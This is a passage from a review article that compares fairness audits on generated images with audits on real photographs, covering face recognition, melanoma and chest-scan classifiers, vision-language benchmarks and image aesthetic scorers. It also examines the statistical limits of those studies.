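White faces had by far the lowest false match rate on all three sets, as they did among the generated people. This is the study's best-supported finding. Indian faces had an above-average false match rate on all three sets, although only slightly on RFW.

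The result for Black faces is much less certain. Their false match rate was the highest of the four groups on RFW, below average on BFW and at the median on FairFace. Afro-Caribbean faces were among the generated faces with the most false matches. Geradts writes that the shared calibration overstated the evidence for Black faces on both BFW and RFW, but the shift on BFW was zero. On RFW, the calibration understated the evidence for Asian faces about as much as for White ones.

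The claim that the direction of bias carries over from generated to real images therefore holds for European faces compared with the rest, and fairly well for Indian faces. The real-image datasets, BFW and RFW, can't confirm the order of all 18 groups because they have only four broad categories. Neither has a separate group for Indonesian or Afro-Caribbean people, for whom the generated test gave the most striking results.

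The conclusion about size is sound, but it also applies to photographs. The spread was 0.77 to 1.17 on BFW and only 0.21 to 0.36 on RFW. The two real sets therefore differ by about a factor of three, more than the two generators do. Qwen's results are close to BFW's, and FLUX.2's lie between those of the two real sets, so there is no single real value for judging either generator.

Image quality is part of the reason. RFW's photographs are clear, so scores for the same person and for different people lie far apart in every group, and LRs have little room to shift. False match rates on RFW still differed between groups by a factor of 6 to 19, so RFW shows a large bias in false match rates but a small one in LRs. *Vec2Face+ for Face Dataset Generation* (2025) also reports that real sets disagree. For Asian and White faces, the accuracy gaps between men and women reversed between BFW and BA-test,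 a set that also balances pose, brightness and image quality.

Results from FairFace, like those from generated images, depend on how the researcher handles duplicates. The photographs have no names attached, so two similar ones may show two people or the same person twice. When Geradts left out pairs with a similarity of 0.75 or more, the highest group rate was 8.7 times the lowest. With a cut-off of 0.80, it was 15.7 times the lowest.

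Geradts also tested a way to reduce the gaps without using group labels. T-norm compares the face in question with 600 other faces and adjusts its score s by the mean μ and standard deviation σ of those comparisons:

$$s'=\frac{s-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

A variant of T-norm that uses only the 100 highest scores halved the spread on generated video, from 0.75 to 0.37. It also reduced the false match gaps between groups in degraded FairFace photographs. On the real surveillance images in SCface, however, it gave an LR above 1 to 4–7% of pairs of different people, which would count as evidence against an innocent suspect. Plain T-norm, combined with a calibration learned from generated CCTV stills, gave an LR above 1 to only 0.5% of these pairs, the same as a calibration learned from SCface itself. Geradts chose that combination after trying several, so it still needs a test on other surveillance images.

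### Melanoma in generated and real patients

Watanabe, Frolov and colleagues ran a similar comparison for melanoma in *Towards Facilitated Fairness Assessment of AI-based Skin Lesion Classifiers*. They trained a generator on about 500,000 dermoscopic images, which are taken through a magnifying instrument held against the skin, from the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). Their prompts covered every combination of two sexes, eight ages and six skin types. The test set had 850 melanoma images for each of the 96 combinations, or 81,600 in total.

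The researchers gave these images and images of real melanomas from the MILK10k collection to three classifiers: DeepGuide, MelaNet and SkinLesionDensenet. They measured the true positive rate, or sensitivity, for each group and subtracted the lowest from the highest. The table compares these gaps.

| Classifier | Attribute | Gap on generated images | Gap on real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGuide | Sex | 0.0114 | 0.0622 |
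| DeepGuide | Age | 0.1148 | 0.0980 |
| DeepGuide | Skin type | 0.0332 | 0.1725 |
| MelaNet | Sex | 0.0115 | 0.0881 |
| MelaNet | Age | 0.4289 | 0.6282 |
| MelaNet | Skin type | 0.1322 | 0.3397 |
| SkinLesionDensenet | Sex | 0.0988 | 0.1569 |
| SkinLesionDensenet | Age | 0.0682 | 0.2220 |
| SkinLesionDensenet | Skin type | 0.1310 | 0.1475 |

Watanabe and colleagues conclude that the patterns are similar for real and generated images, but the gap is smaller on generated images in eight of the nine comparisons, often by a wide margin. They describe MelaNet as the fairest classifier by skin type, but its gap is the largest of the three in both sets of images. They rank SkinLesionDensenet as the fairest by age and call the patterns consistent, although DeepGuide has the smallest gap by age on real images.

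The results on generated and real images agree most closely when broken down by sex. In both sets, DeepGuide and MelaNet detected more melanomas in men, and SkinLesionDensenet detected more in women. The three classifiers also ranked in the same order by size of gap, although DeepGuide and MelaNet were practically tied on generated images.

The real set is too small to confirm most of this. The published rates correspond to 284 melanomas in men and 166 in women. The total of 450 is consistent with *JI-ADF* (2026), a paper on another skin lesion classifier, which lists 360 melanomas in its training data, about four-fifths of MILK10k. MelaNet's gap by sex on real images is 8.8 percentage points, and these counts give it a margin of error of about 9.4 points, so the true gap could be zero or the 1.15 points measured on generated images. DeepGuide's gap is also within its margin of error. Only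 SkinLesionDensenet's gap of 15.7 points is clearly larger than chance would explain.

Small groups also exaggerate the gaps measured on real images. The difference between the highest and lowest rate can't be negative, so random errors tend to increase it. The published rates imply only 16 real melanomas of skin type I and 23 of type V. If a classifier had a true sensitivity of 50% in both groups, their measured rates would still differ by 13 points on average. Including the other skin types can only widen the range. Each generated skin type has 13,600 images, so chance contributes very little to those gaps. Some of the difference between the two columns therefore comes from the small real set, not the generator.

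### Skin types that don't match

The results by skin type are a worse sign for the generator, because no classifier had the same weakest skin type on generated and real images. Dermatologists use the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I, the palest skin, to type VI, the darkest. On generated images, all three classifiers were least sensitive for type IV. On real images, DeepGuide and SkinLesionDensenet were least sensitive for type I, and MelaNet for type V.

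The real groups are so small that their order could easily be wrong. But the agreement between three different classifiers on generated type IV skin suggests that something about those pictures makes melanoma harder to detect. MelaNet and SkinLesionDensenet also did best on generated type VI, but those pictures don't show dark skin convincingly, so the result isn't encouraging for patients with dark skin.

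Watanabe and colleagues acknowledge that the generated skin doesn't become progressively darker from type I to type VI. Neither does the skin in the real images, they note, because lighting and camera settings affect how dark it looks. The generated images may therefore be faithful to the archive, but they can't reveal whether a classifier has trouble with dark skin if the ones labelled as dark skin are no darker than the others.

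The generator also had few examples of darker skin to learn from. *Colorimeter-Supervised Skin Tone Estimation from Dermatoscopic Images for Fairness Auditing* (2026) found strong underrepresentation of darker skin in both MILK10k and ISIC 2020. Generating an equal number of images for each skin type balances the labels but adds no information beyond the generator's training data. In a supplementary test, another model recognised skin type more accurately in generated images than in real ones for every type except I. The prompts therefore change the images in some way, even though the skin doesn't get steadily darker from one type to the next.

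Watanabe and colleagues report Fitzpatrick types for the real images without explaining how they converted MILK10k's skin tone labels. According to the ISIC Archive, MILK10k grades skin tone from 0 for very dark to 5 for very light, and its creators deliberately kept this scale separate from Fitzpatrick types. The two scales run in opposite directions, so matching them level by level would reverse the order.

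Simulation offers more direct control over skin colour. *S-SYNTH* (Kim, Saharkhiz and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, describes images rendered from a layered anatomical model of skin, in which they can set skin colour, hair and lesion shape. Software that outlines lesions showed similar comparative trends on these images and on real ones. But outlining a lesion is a different task from recognising melanoma, and a simulation can still leave out features that matter for diagnosis.

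### Missing benign cases and shared training data

DeepGuide's results show why a small gap can be misleading. It detected only 6.0% of the generated melanomas in men and 4.9% of those in women, so the gap by sex could hardly be large, but a classifier that misses about 95% of melanomas in a test isn't fair in any useful sense. On real images, it detected 24.3% and 18.1%. Men's melanomas were 1.23 times as likely as women's to be detected in the generated set and 1.34 times as likely in the real one. These ratios agree much more closely than the gaps in percentage points do.

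Watanabe and colleagues recommend checking that a classifier has reasonable sensitivity before comparing groups. By that rule, the generated set isn't suitable for testing DeepGuide, at least at the threshold they used.

The set also contains no benign lesions, so it can't be used to measure false alarms. A classifier that called every mole a melanoma would detect all the cancers in every group and have a gap of zero. MelaNet detected 44% of generated melanomas in 20-year-olds and 87% in the age group where it did best. It may recognise melanoma better in older patients, or it may just be more likely to call any lesion on older skin a melanoma. Telling these explanations apart would require benign images, because in the second case MelaNet would also give older patients more false alarms.

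The quality of the generated images is another possible cause of the age gap. The researchers measured it with Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the overall visual features of generated and real images; lower is better. The average FID was 36.9 for 20-year-olds, who made up 0.66% of the training data, and 25.7 for 60-year-olds, who made up 12.5%. MelaNet also had a large age gap on real images, so poor generated images of young patients probably don't explain all of it.

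The theory of shared training data clearly applies here, because MelaNet, SkinLesionDensenet and the generator were all trained on ISIC images. Watanabe and colleagues give DeepGuide's training data as Derm7pt in one place and HAM10000 in another. *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images* (Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler, 2018) describes images distributed through the ISIC archive, so HAM10000 would probably overlap with the generator's data too. Some lesions in the real comparison set also had earlier images in the archive, so neither the generated nor the real test is fully independent of the models' training data.

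Watanabe and colleagues take the weaker performance across data sources as a reason to use a generator and classifier trained on the same kind of data. That may raise the classifier's sensitivity on generated images, but it wouldn't necessarily make the fairness estimate more accurate. If both models were trained on few images of melanoma on dark skin, the generator may leave out the cases that the classifier would miss.

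### Medical scans with larger reference sets

Two studies from one research group had more real data to check their results against. In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to generate chest CT images with and without signs of COVID-19. They tested five classifiers on generated images, a small real set and a real reference set of 71,037 images. Over the seven groups they could rank, the generated set gave the same order as the reference set, a rank correlation of 1.00, compared with 0.61 for the small real set.

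There are two reasons to be cautious about the perfect score. The reference set came from a pool of images, most of which had also been used to train the generator. And a separate classifier recognised the requested age group in only 33–37% of generated scans, when guessing would give 20%. Either that classifier was poor or many scans didn't show the intended age. In the second case, a perfect ranking of groups defined by sex and age would be rather surprising.

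In *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) used a cleaner reference, consisting of chest X-rays that they had not used to train either the generators or the classifier. They measured how well the classifier separated images with and without each of 14 findings, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table shows the average error relative to the reference for combinations of age, sex and race.

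| Test images | Nine rarest combinations | Nine most common combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Small real set | 0.074 | 0.010 |
| Generated by CompDiff | 0.023 | 0.038 |

Generated images were more accurate for the rare groups and real ones for the common groups. The CT study found the same pattern. This is what one would expect if chance is the main problem with a few photographs and a fixed error is the main problem with a generator. Suppose a group's true sensitivity is p and the generator shifts it by b. With n independent photographs, the average squared error due to chance is p(1 − p)/n, while a very large generated set has a squared error of b². The two are equal when

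$$n=\frac{p(1-p)}{b^2}.$$

If the true sensitivity is 0.8 and the generator is off by 0.05, the break-even point is 64 photographs. The generated set would therefore be the better choice if there were only 16 photographs, but not if there were 400. However, the generator's error, b, is unknown for a rare group because there are few photographs with which to measure it.

The number of images can also overstate the amount of evidence. In the CT study, real images became more accurate once a group had about 1,500 of them. Its small real set contained about 90 images per patient, so 1,500 images could come from only 17 people.

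The size of the error again depended on the generator. The X-ray study measured the underdiagnosis rate, which is the share of images with disease that the classifier labels as having no finding. The rate on CompDiff's images differed from the rate on real images by 0.097, compared with 0.235 and 0.284 for the other two generators. Even the smallest error is nearly 10 percentage points, and the comparison covers only one classifier.

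### Other tests with generated faces

Some sets of generated faces produce much the same ranking of face recognisers by overall accuracy as real photographs do. Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) tested 24 recognisers on 12 generated and seven real sets in *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces*. The two best generated sets, MorphFace and Vec2Face, had an average rank correlation of 0.87 with the real sets across four measures of error, which is close to the agreement among the real sets themselves.

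*SIG* (Nzalasse, Raj and colleagues, 2024) introduced ControlFace10k, a set of 3,336 generated people balanced by race, gender and age, to help measure bias in face recognition. Its average rank correlation with the real sets was the worst, at −0.52, so recognisers that did well on photographs tended to do badly on it. Borsukiewicz and colleagues attribute this to different people looking too much alike and to the images looking very different from real photographs. Balancing a set by group is evidently not enough to make it a good test. Borsukiewicz and colleagues also don't break down errors by group, so the good results for MorphFace and Vec2Face don't show that either set can be used to measure fairness gaps correctly.

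Earlier work found similar problems with identity. In *On the use of automatically generated synthetic image datasets* (2021), generated people were more similar to each other than real people were, and the worst false matches it shows were all between feminine-looking faces. *Limitations of Face Image Generation* (Rosenberg, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) found that prompts such as "an Indian man" produced people who looked quite similar. Using personal names in the prompts instead produced more varied faces.

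They then compared one recogniser's accuracy on three generated sets with its accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of real photographs. Accuracy was lower on the generated faces in every comparison except for White faces in one set of generated celebrities, where it was higher. A researcher who had used that set alone would have overestimated the recogniser's accuracy for White people and underestimated it for everyone else.

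## Generated and real images compared in models that judge or score people

When a VLM judges who deserves a job, or an image scorer rates a portrait, there is no correct answer, so researchers can only check whether the model treats groups the same way in generated images as in real ones. Two large benchmarks include this check and report close agreement. However, a 2026 study of image scorers used a more tightly controlled edit and found that one scorer's apparent preference for darker skin in generated images reversed in photographs.

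### Similar accuracy on generated and real portraits

Wang and colleagues replaced the generated faces in part of *VLBiasBench* with randomly chosen FairFace photographs of people with the same race or gender label, and left the questions unchanged. Across 15 VLMs, accuracy on the multiple-choice questions changed by an average of 3.4 percentage points for race and 3.0 for gender. Three versions of MiniGPT account for most of these changes. On the race questions, the accuracy of the other 12 models changed by about 1.4 points on average. MiniGPT4-vicuna-13b rose from 39.8% to 54.6% and moved from 12th place to seventh.

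A model can have similar average accuracy on generated and real images but different gaps between groups. Suppose it answers correctly for 80% of the men and 60% of the women in generated pictures, and for 70% of each in photographs. Its average accuracy is 70% in both sets, but the gap is 20 points in the generated pictures and zero in the photographs. Wang and colleagues don't report accuracy for each group, so this part of their comparison doesn't measure fairness gaps.

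These questions also depend very little on the picture, because the text supplies the evidence and the picture shows only what kind of person the question is about. In one item, the police stopped the person in the picture outside an arena, and the model has to say whether he committed a crime. The correct answer is "unknown", whoever the picture shows. A model that ignored the picture would score the same on generated and real faces. Asking the same questions with a blank picture would show how much of the agreement between generated and real faces comes from models ignoring the picture.

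In another part of the benchmark, the evidence is in the scene, such as a person's posture or expression, and Wang and colleagues had no labelled photographs to replace those pictures. A model's results on portraits are a poor guide to its results on scenes. Blip2-flan-t5-xl came second among the 15 open models on the portrait questions, with 69.3% correct, but tenth on the scene questions, with 32.2%. The two sets of questions differ somewhat because the researchers discarded many badly drawn scenes, but a drop of that size shows that the two parts test different abilities. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that FairFace consists mostly of simple portraits and that models may behave differently in real surroundings.

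The storytelling test, which compares how positive a model's stories are about different groups, comes closer to measuring a fairness gap. Wang and colleagues repeated about a tenth of the items with FairFace photographs instead of generated pictures. The ranking of 17 models hardly changed, with correlations of 0.993 for race and 0.988 for gender, but the difference between groups was smaller with photographs in 33 of 34 comparisons. The average difference fell from 0.102 to 0.070 for race and from 0.097 to 0.073 for gender, so the average with generated pictures was almost 50% larger for race and about a third larger for gender.

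Wang and colleagues suggest that the photographs produced smaller differences because they are plain portraits, while many of the generated pictures show actions and backgrounds. If so, part of the larger gap may come from the scenes generated for each group. A detailed scene may also give the model more to write about, which would exaggerate any existing difference in how it treats groups. Testing photographs with equally detailed scenes would help separate these explanations.

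The high correlations also don't show whether a model favors the same groups in generated and real images. If a model wrote its warmest stories about Asian people when given generated pictures and its coldest when given photographs, the difference between the highest and lowest groups could still be the same. The ranking of models may also partly reflect writing style, since InstructBlip-flan-t5-xxl, which gives very brief answers, had the smallest difference for both race and gender in both sets of pictures.

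### Cooks and programmers in photographs

Raj and colleagues compared selections group by group, which is more informative. They took photographs of people cooking or programming from PATA, an existing collection, and paired people doing the same activity. Five VLMs then chose between the people in each pair for a related role. The photographs show Black, Caucasian, East Asian, Hispanic and Indian men and women, so with two activities and five models there are 100 selection rates to compare with the rates on generated pictures.

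The average difference was 2.9 percentage points and the largest was 50. The next table breaks this down by model, in percentage points.

| Model | Average difference, cooking | Average difference, programming | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.5 | 0.6 | 6.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 5.2 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 10.0 | 4.5 | 50.0 |

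The overall average is low, but the results for Black cooks differ seriously between photographs and generated pictures. In photographs, LLaVA-1.6 selected Black men, Black women, Caucasian men and Caucasian women 50% of the time each. In generated pictures, it still selected the Caucasian cooks 50% of the time but never selected a Black one. A researcher who used only the generated pictures would report that the model excludes Black cooks completely.

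DeepSeek-VL2 erred in the other direction. It selected Black women as cooks 41.7% of the time in photographs and 54.2% of the time in generated pictures. Over all 100 rates, errors in opposite directions almost cancel, leaving an average signed difference of 0.03 points. That average doesn't show whether the gap for a particular group is right, and the generator's effect clearly doesn't cancel in a comparison of LLaVA-1.6 with DeepSeek-VL2.

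The largest difference reported for GPT-5.2 is probably a misprint. The published rate for East Asian male programmers is 3.75% in photographs and 43.75% in generated pictures. Nearly all the rates in the comparison are multiples of 1/48, so each group probably had 48 answers. The rate of 43.75% is 21/48, but 3.75% is not a multiple of 1/48. If the rate for photographs was also 43.75%, GPT-5.2's results for photographs and generated pictures would match almost perfectly, and the overall average difference would fall to about 2.5 points.

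Much of the agreement is too close to be fully reassuring. If a model's true selection rate were one in three, two samples of 48 independent answers would differ by chance by an average of nearly eight points. Yet 76 of the 100 pairs of rates differ by no more than 0.01 points, including all 20 for Llama 3.2. The models may have mostly answered from the group names in the answer options, which were the same for both sets of pictures. But when Raj and colleagues removed the pictures from their main test, some of Llama 3.2's selections changed, which makes its perfect match here harder to explain. The published tables may also contain an error. Repeating the PATA questions with blank pictures and publishing the individual answers would help explain the agreement.

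Even perfect agreement would apply to only a small part of *VIGNETTE*, because the photographs show just two of its activities and five racial or ethnic groups. This comparison doesn't test whether the results for disabled people, older people or Sikhs also hold for photographs. Cooking and programming are common subjects for photographers, so the generator probably had many examples to learn from. It may rely more on stereotypes for people and activities that were rare in its training data, which also have the fewest photographs to check against. The 100 cooking pairs from a second generator don't fill these gaps, because they contain no photographs.

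Generated images may also affect a model's actual bias, as well as how biased it appears. In-context learning gives a model a few worked examples before the question it has to answer. In a 2026 experiment, measured gender bias was lower when generated images replaced the real ones in those examples. Researchers should therefore report what kind of images the examples use, even when all the test images are photographs.

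### The same skin edit on generated and real faces

In *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, Xu (2026) edited single images to avoid most of the differences between pictures of different people. The study tested four image scorers. LAION-Aesthetics was used to help select the training images for Stable Diffusion, while PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward were trained on people's preferences among generated pictures. ImageReward is built on a different vision-language model from the other three, which use CLIP.

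The edit lightens or darkens only the skin. It uses CIELAB, a colour system in which L\* measures lightness from 0 for black to 100 for white. Software located the skin and changed its L\* by −15, −10, −5, 0, 5, 10 or 15, which gave seven versions of each image. Xu applied this to 54 images from the generator Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and 210 FairFace photographs, for totals of 378 and 1,470 images. The three scorers that also take text received the neutral prompt "a photo".

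For each version, Xu subtracted the score of the unedited original:

$$\Delta_i(d)=\text{score}_i(d)-\text{score}_i(0),$$

where i is the image and d is the change in lightness. Two measures summarise the result. The fidelity index is positive if edits in both directions tend to lower the score. The asymmetry is negative if darker versions score higher than lighter ones, and positive if lighter versions score higher. For example, if darkening and lightening a face both cost 0.1 points, the fidelity index is positive and the asymmetry is zero. If darkening adds 0.1 points and lightening removes 0.1, the fidelity index is zero and the asymmetry is negative.

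A third measure estimates what happens when software uses a scorer to choose the best of several images. Xu repeatedly took four candidates, selected the one with the highest score, and compared its skin tone with that of a random choice. The unit is the individual typology angle (ITA), a scale from dermatology:

$$\text{ITA}=\arctan\!\left(\frac{L^*-50}{b^*}\right)\cdot\frac{180}{\pi}.$$

Here b\* measures how yellow or blue the colour is. Skin with an L\* of 65 and a b\* of 15 has an angle of 45 degrees, and lighter skin has a higher angle. A negative drift therefore means the scorer tends to select darker skin than random selection would.

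| Scorer | Fidelity index, generated | Fidelity index, real | Asymmetry, generated | Asymmetry, real | Drift, generated | Drift, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Aesthetics | −0.005\* | +0.074 | −0.211 | +0.032 | −26.1° | +0.2°\* |
| PickScore | +0.256 | +0.088 | −0.051\* | −0.008\* | −5.2° | −3.2° |
| HPSv2 | +0.0013 | −0.0008 | −0.0027 | +0.0022 | −14.3° | +4.3° |
| ImageReward | −0.019\* | +0.012\* | +0.014\* | +0.016\* | −0.2°\* | −1.3°\* |

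An asterisk after a number marks a result that Xu could not reliably distinguish from zero after correcting for the number of tests.

LAION-Aesthetics gave higher scores to darker skin on generated faces, and choosing the highest-scoring of four images shifted the average skin tone by 26.1 degrees, about one step on the Fitzpatrick scale. On photographs, it slightly favoured lighter skin, and the same selection no longer shifted the average. Its scores for photographs were highest near the original skin tone and fell as the skin became lighter or darker.

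Only four of the 12 comparisons reversed, meaning that both results were statistically significant but had opposite signs. One was the asymmetry for LAION-Aesthetics, and the other three were for HPSv2. PickScore's fidelity index and drift kept their signs but became smaller. ImageReward showed no reliable effect in either set. The results suggest that effects found on generated images may not transfer to real ones, but they don't show that generated images usually give the wrong direction.

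HPSv2's drift went from 14.3 degrees towards darker skin to 4.3 degrees towards lighter skin. This change is far from negligible, and it is probably the best support for the result from LAION-Aesthetics. Xu regards HPSv2's score changes as negligible because they are far smaller than those of LAION-Aesthetics, but each scorer has its own units, and HPSv2's scores may vary over a narrower range. The drift avoids this problem because it depends only on which image scores highest.

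### Possible reasons for the reversal

Xu attributes the strong effect on generated faces to differences in composition and lighting that SDXL adds when it generates different skin tones. This can't fully explain the asymmetry, because each edited image keeps the original's composition and pose and changes only the skin. LAION-Aesthetics gave higher scores to the darkened versions of those 54 pictures, and it is still unclear why it responded differently to the same edit on photographs.

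Lighting is one possibility. If SDXL makes faces too bright or glossy, darkening the skin may make them look more natural. Xu cites an audit of large image collections in which Jared Taylor and colleagues concluded that LAION-Aesthetics might better be called a measure of photorealism. If so, an edit that makes a generated face look more like a photograph would raise its score, even if skin tone itself had no effect.

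The generated and real images also differ in other ways. The 54 generated images show three scenes, each drawn from three random starting points in six skin tones. The confidence intervals treat these images as separate cases, although they come from only nine combinations of scene and starting point. The photographs show 210 different faces, 30 from each of FairFace's seven racial categories. The two groups may also differ in sharpness, cropping and original skin tone.

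The edit also changed measured skin tone more on generated faces than on photographs. One unit of L\* changed the angle by about 3.35 degrees on generated faces and 2.05 degrees on photographs, so the same shift in preference would produce a larger drift, in degrees, on the generated faces. This factor of 1.6 is too small to explain the difference between 26.1 and 0.2, but it makes the exact ratio between those numbers uninformative. A better comparison would use generated faces with the same framing, resolution and range of skin tones as the photographs.

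Changing only the skin tone in a picture revealed effects that comparing different pictures missed. When Xu compared different generated pictures whose prompts asked for different skin tones, the relationship between skin tone and score was not statistically significant. With 54 pictures, the other differences between them were large enough to hide the effect.

Which result matters depends on the images that the scorer will rate. The result on photographs is the better guide if LAION-Aesthetics is used to filter photographs for training a generator. If it is used to choose among SDXL's pictures, the result on those pictures is more relevant, and it would be a mistake to dismiss it as an artifact. LAION-Aesthetics does not favour darker skin in images from every source.

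### Edits that leave the skin alone

If scores fall whether skin is made lighter or darker, this could mean that the scorer responds to skin tone, or that any change to an image lowers its score. To find out which, Xu made three kinds of placebo edit to the 210 photographs, none of them meant to change how light the skin looked. The first applied the same change in lightness to everything except the skin, the second shifted all the colours without changing lightness, and the third blurred the whole image.

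The table gives the fidelity index for each edit. A positive number means that editing lowered the score.

| Scorer | Skin lightness | Background lightness | Colour shift | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Aesthetics | +0.074 | +0.060 | +0.032 | +0.436 |
| PickScore | +0.088 | +0.108 | +0.095 | −0.354 |
| ImageReward | +0.012 | +0.010 | −0.040 | +0.162 |
| HPSv2 | −0.001 | −0.002 | −0.004 | −0.013 |

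For LAION-Aesthetics, the penalty for changing the background was 0.81 times the penalty for changing the skin, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.54 to 1.19. For PickScore, the ratio was 1.22, with an interval from 0.91 to 1.62. Both intervals include 1, so the penalty doesn't seem to depend on whether the edit affects skin, though the intervals are too wide to show that the two penalties are equal.

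Xu calls this response a "fidelity preference", but the name fits some scorers better than others. Only LAION-Aesthetics penalised all four edits, and it lowered its scores about six times as much for blur as for changes in skin lightness. PickScore penalised three edits and gave higher scores to strongly blurred images. ImageReward reliably penalised only blur, and HPSv2 penalised none of the edits.

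The placebo edits would be even more useful on the generated images, where the large asymmetry appeared. If darkening only the background of an SDXL picture also raised its LAION-Aesthetics score, the scorer would probably be responding to brightness. If only darkening the skin raised the score, a preference related to skin would be more likely. Xu ran the placebo edits only on photographs, so the brightness explanation remains untested.

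A penalty for any edit could still be unfair if it were larger for some groups than for others. Xu compared the seven racial categories in the photographs, which gives 21 pairs. For LAION-Aesthetics, the largest difference was between East Asian and Indian faces, and its p-value of 0.014 would be statistically significant on its own. But the largest of 21 differences will often look significant by chance, so Xu repeatedly shuffled the category labels and checked how often the shuffled groups differed by as much. After this correction, only HPSv2 showed a significant difference between groups. With 30 photographs per category, the test could easily have missed moderate differences for the other scorers.

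### A failed test of body width

Xu also tried to measure whether the scorers respond to body width. Xu used SDXL to generate 54 people with different body types, then used software to stretch or squeeze each torso to between 80% and 120% of its original width. LAION-Aesthetics, PickScore and ImageReward all gave their highest scores near the original width. Larger changes in width also distort the pixels more, so this result may reflect the distortion rather than a preference for natural proportions.

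Scores had a correlation of −0.40 with the amount of distortion and almost none with measured body width. But the width measurements barely reflected the stretching, which explained only 2% of their variation. The experiment therefore can't show that body width has no effect on the scores, and Xu draws no conclusion about body bias from it.

The failure led Xu to propose three conditions for testing an attribute by editing pixels:

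1. The edit can change the attribute without changing the composition, pose or background.
2. The edit is reversible and adds no visible flaws that vary with the attribute.
3. A reliable measure shows how much the attribute has changed.

Skin lightness met all three conditions. The edits kept all colours within the range that an image can store, and measured skin tone followed the intended change in about 98% of cases. Body width met none of the conditions, and perceived race and gender would also be difficult to test in this way because they involve hair, facial features and other details that no single scale covers. The conditions therefore suit narrow questions about one element of race at a time, as Sen and Wasow recommend.

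Photographs of people with different natural body shapes would avoid the stretching, but the people would also differ in other ways. In a pilot with 311 photographs of 62 athletes, Xu found that PickScore and ImageReward scores seemed to vary with body shape when each photograph counted as a separate case, but the effect was no longer significant when each athlete counted once. LAION-Aesthetics and HPSv2 scores were related to body shape even then, but the relationship lost significance after adjustment for height, sex and sport. Weightlifters and runners differ in clothing and setting as well as in build, so the photographs couldn't isolate body shape. The sample was also too small to rule out a modest effect.

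### Racial rankings on matched sets

In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid and colleagues found clear differences between racial groups, which may seem to conflict with the results on skin lightness. They paired pictures from three matched sets (the faces by Liang and colleagues, *SocialCounterfactuals* and PAIRS) with prompts about traits and occupations, scored them, and estimated how much of each score depended on race, gender and the combination of the two.

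HPS and ImageReward ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest, even for negative prompts such as "dishonest", which suggests a general advantage for pictures of White people. Another scorer, VQAScore, ranked White people highest for positive prompts but much lower for negative ones.

Prompts about occupations produced the largest gender differences. On average, 27.4 of the 30 prompts with the largest differences for each scorer named an occupation. Men and women each tended to score higher for occupations in which they are the majority in the United States. Men also scored higher for many occupations with a female majority, but Abdel Magid and colleagues found no such advantage for women in occupations with a male majority. The gender differences were smaller in *SocialCounterfactuals*, where uniforms and surroundings also indicate the occupation.

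They also tested using a scorer to steer a generator, with software repeatedly adjusting the generator's starting noise to raise the picture's score. The researchers started from noise that produced, for example, an Asian female doctor, and used the neutral prompt "a photo of a doctor". After optimisation with HPS, their classifier labelled as White 89.2% of the people who had not looked White at the start. The figure was 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP. People who looked White at the start usually still did at the end.

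These percentages depend on a classifier that uses CLIP to compare each picture with photographs of people who reported their own race. HPS is also based on CLIP, so optimising a picture for HPS could shift the features that the classifier relies on, which may inflate the figure for HPS. ImageReward has a different design and still produced a large shift, so the shared use of CLIP is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

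PickScore had a different side effect, raising the share of pictures that a classifier flagged as sexual or otherwise unsuitable by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. This finding matters even if it doesn't hold for photographs, because PickScore is normally used on generated pictures.

The two studies can both be right because Xu changed only skin lightness, while the matched sets also differ in facial features and hair. A scorer that is unaffected by skin lightness but gives lower scores to certain hairstyles more common among Black people would show no preference in a test of skin lightness but a clear racial difference on the matched sets. ImageReward's results fit this pattern, since it ranked White people highest on the matched sets but showed no reliable preference for lighter or darker skin.

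The prompts also differ. "A photo" includes no occupation or trait that a scorer could associate with a group, so a scorer that rates men higher for "engineer" could still rate men and women equally for "a photo".

The racial rankings come from generated pictures, so they may depend partly on the generator. Abdel Magid and colleagues acknowledge that their matched pictures can differ in earrings, facial hair or small background details. If one group's pictures also look more polished, that group may score higher because of the polish. Agreement across three sets of pictures makes it less likely that the rankings come from a quirk of one set, but they could still come from a stereotype that all the generators learned.

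Neither study reports whether the scorers rate White people higher than other groups in photographs. The closest evidence is from the study by Alvero and colleagues, in which attractiveness scorers rated White faces higher than Black ones in both photographs and generated images. The gap was about two to six times as large on generated faces. If HPS and ImageReward behave similarly, they would rank racial groups in the same order on photographs as on generated images, but with smaller differences between the groups.

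## Tests on real and edited photographs

The comparisons so far used photographs as the standard for judging generated images. But photographs of men and women also differ in features other than gender, so if the two kinds of image give different results, either result could be wrong.

### Guessing gender from the surroundings

*Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* examined four collections of photographs used to test models for gender bias. The researchers balanced the numbers of men and women, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time, then trained classifiers to predict a person's gender from limited information. One classifier received only a list of objects that software had detected in the picture. Another received the picture with the person blacked out. Two more received 8-by-8-pixel versions, one keeping only the rough colours and the other only the brightness.

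| Information given | COCO-gender | FACET | MIAP | PHASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 76.3% | 70.6% | 73.3% | 81.3% |
| Background | 60.9% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 66.3% |
| Colour | 56.3% | 57.0% | 57.5% | 68.0% |
| Brightness | 51.0% | 49.9% | 51.7% | 60.1% |

The lists of objects can include clothes. In the paper's example, the list for a picture of a tennis player includes a skirt along with the racket and ball. Clothing therefore probably accounts for some of the 71–81% accuracy. It is a confounder only for researchers who don't consider it part of gender. The background results mostly avoid this problem and are still better than guessing.

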